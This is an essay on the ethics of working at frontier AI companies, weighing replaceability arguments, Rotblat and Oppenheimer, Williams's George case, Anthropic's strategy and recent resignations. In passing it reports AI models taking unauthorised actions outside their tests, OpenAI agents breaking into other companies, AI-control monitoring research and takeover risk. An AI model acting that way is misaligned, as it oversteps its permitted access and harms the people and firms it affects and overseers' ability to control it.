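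Hinton also said that AI would arrive no sooner than 2070, when he would be over 120. Expecting it so late may have made the work easier to enjoy. When Khatchadourian asked whether people could control an AI, Hinton compared it to a child controlling its parents, and said that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, aged 75, after a decade of part-time work there. According to CNN, he said he was leaving to speak freely about the dangers of AI, not to criticise the company. Part of him regretted his life's work. Fortune (2023) quotes him as consoling himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. When asked about his motives, he used to paraphrase J. Robert Oppenheimer, who said that scientists go ahead with anything "technically sweet". He had stopped saying this by 2023,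 according to McNicoll's *Geoffrey Hinton*.

His warnings have since become more urgent. In November 2026 he hosted three evenings of lectures in Toronto by Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of models from human feedback. Hinton said there that superintelligence is closer than people expected and that nobody knows how to control it (Shivaune Field (2026), *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano opened by claiming that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells (2026), *Driverless*). He is still involved in the industry, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Later that month Hinton warned of an AI "Chernobyl" and said that developers were creating "alien beings", in an interview for Channel 4 News (Kennedy, 2026).

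Hinton has explained his work by saying that he was curious and that someone else would have done it if he hadn't. Curiosity explains why someone would want to do the research. The second explanation comes closer to a justification because it is supposed to show that doing the research causes little harm, though Hinton called it an excuse.

### The pull of a sweet problem

Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, made his famous remark on 13 April 1954, while testifying at a hearing about whether he could keep his security clearance. One of the complaints against him was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. Polenberg's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002) reproduces the transcript.

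In 1949 Oppenheimer chaired a committee of scientists that advised against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Oppenheimer testified that the committee disliked the weapon itself and didn't base its advice on technical doubts. By early 1951, Edward Teller and others had found a much better design. Oppenheimer said he couldn't imagine the committee writing in the same tone if it had known of this design in 1949. He said that when scientists see something technically sweet, they do it first and argue about its use after they have succeeded. He recalled that the committee's later reports never mentioned the moral and political issues.

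The new design made the bomb easier to build but no less deadly, so any good moral objection from 1949 was still good in 1951. Curiosity can explain why people stopped raising it, but Oppenheimer also gave a different explanation. He said that if the committee had known what it learned later, it would have thought it almost hopeless to keep the bomb out of Soviet hands, and should have recommended going ahead at full speed. He also had a reason to play down his moral opposition, since it was part of the case against him. His testimony is therefore weaker evidence for the power of curiosity than people usually assume.

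The best defence of curiosity is that nobody can foresee what a discovery will lead to. In 1986 Hinton and two colleagues published an influential paper on how to train neural networks. Doctors now use such networks to read scans, and governments use them to recognise faces in a crowd. If scientists dropped every subject that a tyrant might exploit, they would have to give up most of chemistry. This argument defends basic research well, but it does little to excuse somebody who trains a company's newest model and knows what it can already do. Curious researchers could also study how a neural network reaches its answers, which is at least as interesting as making it more capable.

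Curiosity is a worse reason to build a technology if you doubt that politics can steer it. Oppenheimer's scientists put off arguing about the bomb until it worked, and the United States dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks after the first test. People who trust their government can leave such decisions to it. Hinton expected governments to use AI to terrorize people, so he had little reason to think that arguing about it after the discovery would end well.

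### Rotblat and the colleagues who stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, he explained that he had worked on the bomb only because he feared Germany would build one first. In March he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. By the end of the year it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their own bomb. Rotblat asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

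Rotblat later asked why others who had feared a German bomb didn't leave too. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 memoir, he says the most common reason was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all these people together were a minority, and that most scientists on the project were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

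This is one man's account, four decades later, of what other people were thinking. It also shows that some of those who stayed had a serious moral reason. Germany's defeat took away Rotblat's reason for taking part, but the war with Japan was still killing people.

There is no sign that Rotblat's departure slowed the project, which tested a bomb less than seven months later. It also did not influence his colleagues at the time. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos had a file of allegations that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily refuted them, but the officer still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland.

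Rotblat's influence came later, after he moved into medical physics and helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. But he met former Los Alamos colleagues there, which shows that people could stay until the bomb was finished and still campaign against it afterwards. Rotblat wasn't sure that he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

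Unlike today's worried AI researchers, he could find out when his reason for building the bomb no longer applied, because it depended on whether Germany had a bomb project. Someone who builds AI because a less careful rival might otherwise build it first can nearly always point to another rival. Anyone relying on that reason should decide in advance what would make them stop.

### The replaceability sum

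The replaceability argument is that declining a job changes little, because someone else would do the same work. Suppose a worried researcher would speed up an AI project by 10 days. If she turns the job down, the company hires the next candidate, who speeds it up by 9. Her refusal delays the project by

10 − 9 = 1 day.

By the earlier break-even calculation, even that day is worth having only if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.002 percentage points.

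The philosopher William MacAskill uses the same reasoning about charity. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), he imagines an aid worker who saves ten lives a week. If her replacement would save nine, her taking the job saves only one more life a week. MacAskill then applies this to morally controversial jobs. An engineer who joins an oil company may add almost nothing to its emissions, because somebody else would have taken the job. She can also give much of her salary to charity, which her replacement probably wouldn't do. He doesn't extend the argument to hit men or concentration camp guards.

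The sum is correct if the replacement really would speed up the project by 9 days, but the researcher can only guess at that number. MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that popularised the argument and later retreated from it. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) apologises for having sometimes presented it too simply. One reason for the retreat is that skilled people are scarce. Employers often struggle to fill a post, and the best candidate may be much better than the next. If there is a one in three chance that the company finds nobody suitable, refusing delays the project on average by

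10 − (2/3 × 9) = 4 days.

In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers more than $100 million each, which suggests they are hard to replace. The excuse that someone else would have done the work is also doubtful in Hinton's own case. He kept working on neural networks through years when most of the field had given up on them. Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and others did too, and faster chips would probably have revived the idea eventually, but losing one of so few researchers could have delayed that by years. AI researchers may become easier to replace as AI does more of the research.

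Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, points out that someone who fills a post usually leaves another one empty. Suppose the next candidate already works at a rival AI company, where he speeds up AI by 4 days and his own replacement would speed it up by 3. If our researcher takes the job, the two posts together speed up AI by 10 + 4 = 14 days. If she refuses, they speed it up by 9 + 3 = 12, so her refusal slows AI by two days instead of one. The chain of replacements ends when a company hires someone new to AI or leaves a post empty.

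A researcher's estimate of how much their own departure would delay a project is most misleading when many researchers rely on it. Suppose a project employs 50 people with a rare skill that only ten other people in the world have. If 30 of the employees leave, the ten outsiders fill the first vacancies, and each replacement delays the project by one day. The other 20 posts stay empty, and each delays it by ten days. The total delay is 210 days, although each of the 30, reasoning alone, would have expected to delay the project by one.

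A defender of the calculation can say that one researcher's choice still matters very little, because she can't make the other 29 leave. But she doesn't know how many others will refuse. If there is a one in five chance that the replacements have already run out, her refusal is worth 2.8 days on average. Researchers could also promise to stop only if enough of their colleagues did too, so nobody would have to give up a career for a single day.

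Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) is about the excuse that "it makes no difference whether or not I do it", on which the philosopher Jonathan Glover wrote a well-known paper. In one of Glover's examples, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each eating a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but they all lose their lunch. Glover thought only consequences matter, and his objection to the excuse is that small consequences add up. If a thousand researchers each bring a dangerous system forward by a day, it arrives nearly three years sooner.

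Refusing a job can also influence other people. Newspapers around the world reported Hinton's departure from Google, and some readers must have taken the danger more seriously because of it. Hardly anyone notices when an unknown engineer turns down an offer, though friends and former classmates might. Accepting a job also affects what people think, because a company looks more responsible when it employs well-known researchers who worry about AI.

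### The same discount for good and harm

People tempted by the replaceability argument often apply it only to the harm they do. Suppose our researcher would also fix ten dangerous faults a year, while the next candidate would fix nine. If her contribution to speed counts as one day instead of ten, her contribution to safety should count as one fault instead of ten. A reply to MacAskill on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog suggests that people forget this because they feel wholly responsible for the good they do but see the blame for harm as shared with everyone else involved.

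If the next candidate doesn't care about safety and would fix none of the faults, the researcher can fairly take credit for fixing all ten. Her case for taking the job then depends on how much she differs from that candidate, which is the opposite of arguing that anyone could do it.

Self-interest also makes the argument attractive. According to Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will*, people mostly use it when they would lose something by refusing. An AI researcher who refuses may give up a fortune and extremely interesting work. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to check it with someone who has no personal stake in the decision.

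### George the chemist

In Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes a harder case for anyone who wants to refuse. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, and the strain of his wife's job is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that if George refuses, the job will go to a rival who has no scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal.

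If George refuses the job, a rival who would speed up the weapons more will take it. Suppose George would bring the weapons forward by 2 days and the rival by 9. By accepting, George delays them by a week and also feeds his family. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on everyone's happiness, should say that he ought to accept. Many worried AI researchers similarly argue that careful people should build AI because careless people otherwise will.

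Williams thought this was the wrong answer for George. On the utilitarian view, George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does himself, so what he must do with his life depends on his rival's plans. Williams thought that if opposing these weapons is central to George's life, it is absurd to expect him to stop whenever someone else's intentions change the utilitarian calculation. He called this demand an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between what people do and what they most deeply believe.

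One reply is that George is being squeamish, since the people whom the weapons kill won't be comforted to know that he refused to take part. Williams answered that George's reluctance expresses his belief that the work is wrong, so it is more than an unpleasant feeling to weigh against other feelings. Calling him squeamish doesn't show that the belief is false.

But Williams didn't think integrity should always come first. In his other example, a traveller called Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one. Williams supposed that Jim should probably accept. Here the villagers are present and begging him to do so, and he knows what will happen if he refuses.

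A researcher who fears extinction may feel like Jim, because so many lives are at stake. But her knowledge is closer to George's, or worse, because she has to guess how careless her replacement would be, whether her employer will let her be careful, and whether any of it will matter years later. George also couldn't work half-heartedly for long, because a laboratory that wanted zeal would eventually notice, and he would then have to work harder on the weapons or lose the job. Integrity isn't always a reason to refuse, either, since someone whose deepest commitment is to making AI safe might betray that commitment by staying away.

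Another objection to taking the job is complicity, the responsibility that people share when they knowingly help with a wrong. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a hit man who is about to shoot someone. It would still be wrong to shoot the victim yourself a moment earlier. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, James Christensen argues that governments that sell arms to brutal regimes often can't justify the sale by saying that the victims would be no worse off, partly because of what such a sale expresses. MacAskill answers the complicity objection by arguing that if nobody is worse off because you took a job, your taking it has harmed nobody.

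How complicit an AI researcher is depends on which danger comes true. Forge argues that people who design weapons are responsible for their effects, but weapons have few harmless uses, whereas most people use AI for harmless things. If a secret police force misuses a general-purpose model, its officers deserve most of the blame. If the model escapes human control, there may be no other wrongdoer, so the people who built it are much more directly responsible for the harm.

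### Two kinds of doubt about politics

Someone who doubts politics may think that governments are too weak to stop AI companies, or that governments will misuse whatever the companies build. These two doubts have opposite effects on the replaceability argument.

The argument that someone else would do the work anyway is stronger if governments are too weak to stop the company from hiring a replacement or its rivals from doing the same work. A law that limited every company would also bind the replacements, so a researcher who has some faith in politics can refuse the job and campaign for such a law. If she and others succeed, they could delay the technology by months, instead of the day gained by one refusal. Researchers who consider politics hopeless give up that possibility, and should ask whether they hold this view partly because it lets them keep their jobs.

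If governments will misuse AI, each day by which a researcher speeds it up does more harm, so even a small contribution matters more. It also matters less whether a careful person does the work. The army will get George's weapons in the end, and a government can buy a careful company's model or order the company to hand it over. Groves's remark at dinner taught Rotblat that a government he was glad to help might have plans of its own. A researcher could still prefer to arm the less dangerous of two governments, or try to build a model that refuses to help a tyrant. But it makes little sense to claim both that politicians will use any powerful AI for terror and that it matters greatly which company supplies it.

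In 2015 Hinton mainly feared governments, so the thought that somebody else would have done the work gave him only limited comfort. The takeover that Christiano now fears could happen without any politician misusing the technology. If that is the main danger, how carefully a company trains and tests its models matters a great deal. The case for taking George's job is then strongest, provided that the people who take it can change what the company does.

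## Does a worried researcher do more good inside an AI company or outside it?

Dario Amodei trained as a biologist and turned to AI in 2014 because he hoped it would speed up the search for cures. He soon came to fear it as well, and wondered whether he should work on it at all. He thought the danger depended on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. In the second of his essays on pacing, he contrasts this with the way people sometimes imagined building AI, as a roll of the dice with a fixed probability of disaster. If he's right, it matters a great deal who the developers are.

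Some researchers who accepted this reasoning have since left Anthropic, the company he founded on it. They doubt that careful employees can change a company's course enough to make up for speeding up the AI race.

### The race to the top

Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", by which he means that a company can press its rivals to copy its careful practices by showing that they are compatible with commercial success. He doesn't mean that Anthropic should finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes a dangerous one. Rivals can use the safety methods the company publishes, and they may have to match its practices to attract good staff. The public can also demand that rivals disclose the same kind of information as the company does.

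Amodei's most concrete example is recruitment. When somebody joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. That's plausible, since the companies compete fiercely for the same people. But he doesn't name the practices or the companies, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, considers the strategy deeply flawed but accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

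Amodei admits that the strategy has a cost. A company has more influence on its rivals when it leads, but a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field. An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the balance. Suppose four companies are building advanced AI, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is

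1 − 0.95^4 = 18.5 per cent.

A more careful company then joins them, with a risk of 3 per cent, and its example lowers each rival's risk to 4 per cent. The total becomes

1 − 0.97 × 0.96^4 = 17.6 per cent,

so the world is slightly safer even though one more company is taking risks. But if the extra competition also makes the rivals hurry, and their risk falls only to 4.5 per cent, the total rises to 19.3 per cent. The careful company has then made things worse, although every one of its rivals is safer than before. Nobody knows the real risks to within half a percentage point.

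Good practices can also spread from outside the industry. *Reflections on AISI*, a first-hand account of Britain's AI Security Institute, describes its early research on AI control, which means preventing harm from a model that may be working against its developers. No company had such defences at the time, so the researchers simulated them and then attacked the simulations. OpenAI and Anthropic now both use monitoring systems of this kind. The companies may have developed them independently, but the institute's researchers were able to work on the problem early without jobs at a frontier company.

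Bad practices can spread too. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a research infrastructure team, and left in summer 2026. Zarkesh (2026) complains in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that Anthropic has dropped its commitment to stop improving its models under certain conditions even if its rivals continued. A rival that wants to drop a similar promise can now cite Anthropic as a precedent. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. Zarkesh gives the company a great deal of credit for recent sacrifices, such as delaying the training of its next model, but still finds the company's overall effect on the world hard to justify.

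### Why Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy studying the dangers of AI. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help write the document describing how its model Claude should behave. He sets out his reasons and an unusually long list of doubts in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

He thinks that Claude's written character could matter in many ways nobody has foreseen, and that his background suits him to working on it. After years of writing about alignment from a distance, he also wants to learn what happens when people try to apply such ideas. He believes that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because he prefers the present world to one without the company. But he doesn't think his decision depends on this, since a person can do good work at a company that is harmful overall.

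A strong objection to the work Carlsmith chose is that most of the danger may come from models that disobey their instructions, and better instructions won't help with those. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this, but he answers that a model could also do terrible things while following instructions, much as King Midas suffered from getting exactly what he asked for.

He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and says Anthropic could play an important part in the disaster. He thinks the benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify the risk for any company, and that the only viable excuse for trying to build it is that someone else will otherwise. He thinks Anthropic may at some point need to drop out of the race unilaterally, and he isn't confident that it would.

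Someone can therefore join a frontier company without believing that it has a good plan, or even that a sensible world would allow it to exist in its present form. But Carlsmith wrote this before he started, so he was predicting what he could achieve there. He hoped he would admit it and leave if he came to think he had made a mistake.

### Can employees change what a company does?

The best evidence that employees can influence an AI company from inside concerns its politics. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers openly criticised it. Employees say they also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with state legislators. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill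 on independent audits in California.

Elite researchers can influence company policy because they are so hard to replace, but they aren't the only influence on it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company bases its policies on what it sees in its own technology, and executives were also responding to public anger about AI.

It is harder to show that employees can stop a company from building a dangerous model. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after models from both companies took unauthorised actions outside their tests. They did so partly because of growing concern among their staff, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Yet OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

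People who have left AI companies often describe managers who listened politely and carried on as before. New York magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in October 2026, and the Chinese site Huxiu (2026) summarised the interviews. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, recalled that its leaders were very good at hearing everyone's concerns, agreeing with them and then doing nothing.

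Some of OpenAI's safety staff had reached a similar conclusion by 2024. Jan Leike, who co-led a team meant to work out how to control superintelligence, resigned that May, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained by August.

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model releases. By his account, he and his colleagues were so busy rushing from one release to the next that they could hardly think about changing the process. He resigned and wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants, with enough safeguards that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

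These accounts come from people who gave up. An employee who persuaded a company to fix a dangerous fault would have less reason to leave, and confidentiality rules might prevent her from telling anyone. So the accounts show that influence often fails, but not how often.

### Why Coxon and Benton left

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, spent three years working on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months there. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his announcement. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped how much was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

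Coxon argues that rushing to solve alignment "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available", and he thinks there may be one, though he doesn't claim that alignment is impossible. He thinks OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face made agreements between American companies more likely, and he suggests that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

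Coxon told New York magazine that he made up his mind after talking to Anthropic's head of research about the company's plans for the next year. As he remembers it, some of the people involved no longer expected regulation to arrive in time, and thought international cooperation even less likely. Their doubts about politics were a reason to keep building. Coxon had expected all of society to take the problem seriously by the time superintelligence was near. The plan he heard assumed it wouldn't, and he didn't want to take part in it.

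Shortly before Coxon resigned, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) also doubts that politicians will act, but for a reason that could be fixed. He argues that nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier. A company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing, and people are unlikely to demand limits on something they can't see. He therefore wants independent assessments, and wants companies to report near misses as well as accidents.

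Access to the newest models has been one of the best reasons to work inside an AI company. That reason weakens as outside evaluators get similar access, which Anthropic has begun to give METR. Outside evaluators can study a model without owning shares in the company that made it. But they can't fix the faults they find, and a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it if it dislikes their conclusions.

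METR has already shown some independence. In October it questioned the methods behind Anthropic's report on the risks of its own models, a dispute that Mowshowitz (2026) covers in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to conclude the risk was low, but it thought the report was far from adequate to rule out misalignment.

### Adding up the effects

To compare two jobs, a researcher has to consider what would happen if she took neither. The effect of a job on the risk is

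(risk she removes − risk her replacement would remove) − (risk she adds − risk her replacement would add).

The researcher reduces risk through safety work and influence on decisions, and adds risk by speeding up the race. The figures in this table are invented. Each unit is a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, equivalent to about 8,200 lives.

| | Safety job at an AI company | Capabilities job at an AI company | Job with an outside evaluator |
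|---|---|---|---|
| Risk she removes | 12 | 3 | 7 |
| Risk her replacement would remove | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Risk she adds | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| Risk her replacement would add | 3 | 16 | 0 |
| Overall benefit | 3 | −3 | 5 |

The safety job does some good, but she would do more as an evaluator. That could easily change. If the person the evaluator would otherwise hire could remove 5 units instead of 2, her working there would add only 2, and she should take the safety job. Showing that a job does some good isn't enough, because the same person might do more elsewhere. Carlsmith says much of his own uncertainty was about this.

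Working at an AI company is harder to justify for a capabilities researcher, whose job is to make models more powerful. Her work directly speeds up the race, so she needs a lot of influence to compensate. She may have it, since companies badly want to keep such people. If she could use it to remove 8 units of risk instead of 3, her job would do good overall. But if she never objects to anything, she can't use her influence to justify the job.

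The later choices of those who left fit this pattern. Coxon and Zarkesh had both worked on making models more capable, and both stopped doing that work. Benton continued doing safety work for a different employer.

The effect of her leaving also depends on who leaves with her. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) points out that frequent departures interrupt research and unsettle the people who remain. This delays a dangerous project if capabilities researchers leave, but if safety researchers leave, work on the safeguards is delayed instead. If only the most worried people resign, the company may carry on at nearly the same speed with fewer people to object. This is the strongest argument against urging all safety-minded researchers to leave, but it is much weaker for a capabilities researcher who can't move to safety work.

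### How hard is alignment?

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he says that alignment could well be as hard as the Apollo programme, rather than about as hard as building a steam engine, and that nobody has yet seen much evidence against this.

The value of working inside depends on how hard alignment is. If it is like building a steam engine, ordinary engineers can fix most faults as they notice them, and a worried researcher adds little that her replacement wouldn't. If it is like the Apollo program, exceptional people with enough time and money might determine whether it succeeds. If it is much harder still, no team inside a company is likely to finish in time, and slowing the race may be the most valuable thing anyone can do. Mowshowitz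 similarly considers Anthropic a great company if its methods can solve the problem, but far from adequate if they can't.

Nolan reports that Hubinger, who is still at Anthropic, said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, said that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". These statements show that safety work inside AI companies is badly needed, but not that it will succeed.

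There is reasonable evidence that employees can influence a company's politics, and some evidence that safety methods spread between companies. Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up the field, but nobody has measured by how much. The figures for replacements are the least certain, because nobody can observe what would have happened with a different person in the job. Carlsmith and Zarkesh list nearly the same harms and benefits, without trying to put numbers on them, but disagree about whether Anthropic makes the world safer.

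### Beliefs that make the work easier

When there are so few measurements, people can easily believe whatever suits them, and Yoshua Bengio says he did. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an October 2026 letter to AI researchers, Bengio (2026) recalls that he long played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that the danger was remote and that other people would find a solution first, until ChatGPT changed his mind.

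Zarkesh describes how this can affect a whole company. Anthropic justifies building frontier AI largely by saying that it can't trust others to lead, so it has a reason to keep thinking badly of OpenAI and China. If its rivals were more responsible than it believed, its own contribution to the race would be harder to defend. Employees who think of themselves as altruists also become less comfortable with their own work as they become less cynical about other people's. Zarkesh realized how strong the effect had been only after leaving.

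Jeff Wu, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, gave New York magazine a similar account. He thought OpenAI emphasised the enormous benefits of AI, which encouraged it to play down the most extreme risks. Anthropic emphasised the dangers, and told itself that it had to race because its rivals were irresponsible. Both attitudes led the companies to build more powerful AI.

Kokotajlo calls the usual reasoning a moral debt. A company gains power by building technology it considers dangerous, and promises to use that power for good later. It can keep putting off that promise as long as it has rivals. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI can't be built safely. But that conclusion will be very hard to reach for an organisation that depends on AI for its income and whose employees have devoted their careers to it.

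The convenient beliefs may still be true. Anthropic may have good reasons to distrust OpenAI, whose agents broke into other companies. Zarkesh welcomes OpenAI's publication of its perplexity scores as a conciliatory gesture, but concedes that OpenAI may have proposed a measure that suits it.

### Pay and shares

Owning shares in an AI company can also bias a researcher's judgment. Before Anthropic went public, Nolan reported that its valuation could approach $2 trillion. At that valuation, an employee with 0.001% of the company would own shares worth $20 million. If a slowdown cut the company's value by a tenth, she would lose $2 million. She might still support the slowdown, but she'd have a strong reason to look for flaws in the case for it.

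Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving before six months, the time he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) employees have to stay before any shares become theirs. He can't profit from a higher price for Anthropic, which answers the suspicion that talk of extinction is a way to advertise its power. He still owns part of OpenAI, so he has some financial interest, though he criticised both companies.

People who leave after longer careers usually keep the shares they have earned, so resigning doesn't always remove the incentive to protect a company's value. Zarkesh stayed nearly two years and presumably still has some shares. Carlsmith planned to keep his spending low enough that he could leave, or see his shares lose their value, without hardship. This precaution is sensible, but readers can't verify that he follows it. He also admitted that he already owned other investments that would rise with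 the AI industry.

### Who can speak freely?

Leaving usually makes it easier to criticise an employer, but companies have sometimes tried to stop former employees from doing so. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. He expected to lose about $2 million in shares as a result, but he kept them. According to TIME, he and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then called for a "right to warn", with protection from reprisals and a way to raise concerns anonymously.

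Some insiders can speak publicly too. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon soon after Coxon announced his resignation, and Marks added that more senior employees are more worried. Before Carlsmith started at Anthropic, he and the company agreed that he would need its approval only to write about his own work there. He knew that loyalty to colleagues, confidential information and lack of time might still keep him quiet, and said that if they did, he would treat it as a strong reason to leave.

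Employees elsewhere may not be as safe. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three people who say it punished them for speaking out about safety. The company disputes this and accuses them of mishandling sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Whoever is right, other employees will probably be more careful about what they say.

Resigning can also attract far more attention than a memo. Newton (2026) reports in *The AI safety vibe shift* that Coxon's post got 159 million views. Someone who gives up a job to issue a warning is also harder to dismiss. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thinks people had largely dismissed warnings about AI because they came from companies, which might be marketing their products or seeking helpful regulation.

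Ian Krietzberg of Puck News told Fortune (2026) that Coxon had exposed no specific wrongdoing and revealed nothing about the companies that wasn't already public. That criticism is fair, and it limits what his post can prove. Fortune also criticized him for offering ordinary people little advice on what to do. He did mention pacing agreements and a temporary ban, but in too little detail for a legislator to use.

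Many researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but Nolan considered this case unusual because people still at Anthropic confirmed what Coxon said. Coxon had no job to protect, and Hubinger and Marks knew what was happening inside the company then. Together they were more convincing than a former or current employee would have been alone. Amodei called for a slowdown the same month, but the recent security incidents could explain that just as well as Coxon's post could.

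### Fatalism

In Booth's (2026) interview, *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, Coxon said that a kind of fatalism kept his colleagues in their jobs. They had accepted that the race was happening, he said, so they tried to make their own work as safe as they could. Some did this while thinking there was a decent chance that the whole thing would spiral out of control.

He also told New York magazine that staying can be a way to cope with feeling powerless. An employee can at least watch the next model being trained, and it's easy to confuse watching with having some control. Kokotajlo remembered that after he left, a researcher told him he was now nobody and asked who would protect him.

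AI researchers are unusually powerful employees, as Curi's reporting shows, and their companies have access to presidents and legislators that most citizens lack. Researchers who treat political failure as inevitable forget that they are among the few people who could make it less likely. Accepting the race and just trying to make it safer would be reasonable if nobody could influence it.

The leaders of AI companies can also sound helpless. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that racing forward at all costs seems absurd to anyone who understands the stakes, but Axios found that executives and researchers increasingly think they can't safely slow down unless others do too. Bengio complains that company heads say they have a choice but act as if they don't.

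Researchers can reject fatalism without resigning. Coxon, for example, asked other researchers to consider calling for different conditions. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic is in an extraordinary position to do good, provided it learns to trust its competitors enough to make a deal with them. Benton believes many of his former colleagues want to do the right thing but feel trapped, because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped.

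### What do the people who leave have to gain?

Bengio tells anyone who puts safety first to leave the frontier companies. He grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources. But he thinks safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the company's main goal of releasing the next model. He also doubts that governments will regulate AI in time, even though the companies are asking them to.

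Bengio has a stake in the advice he gives. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and his letter invites researchers to join efforts like it. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, and Bengio says he has a plan to secure billions more. He has no shareholders to please, but the founder of a nonprofit can still want staff, money and influence, and can overestimate his own project.

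Other people who left have similar interests. METR matters more if the public thinks companies can't assess themselves, and so does AVERI, an auditing organisation founded by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research. Anyone who gives up a fortune on principle will also want to believe it was worth it. These interests are usually much smaller than a stake in a company worth $2 trillion, but they are a reason to examine the claims of people who leave as carefully as those of people who stay.

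Bengio's case for LawZero also resembles Amodei's case for Anthropic. Both men believe that people with the right motives should build advanced AI in a better way, and both need a lot of money to do it. Bengio writes that LawZero is running its own race to avoid a catastrophic loss of control. A nonprofit is under less pressure to sell a product before it is safe. But OpenAI also began as a nonprofit, so a researcher should ask what would keep LawZero from changing as it grew.

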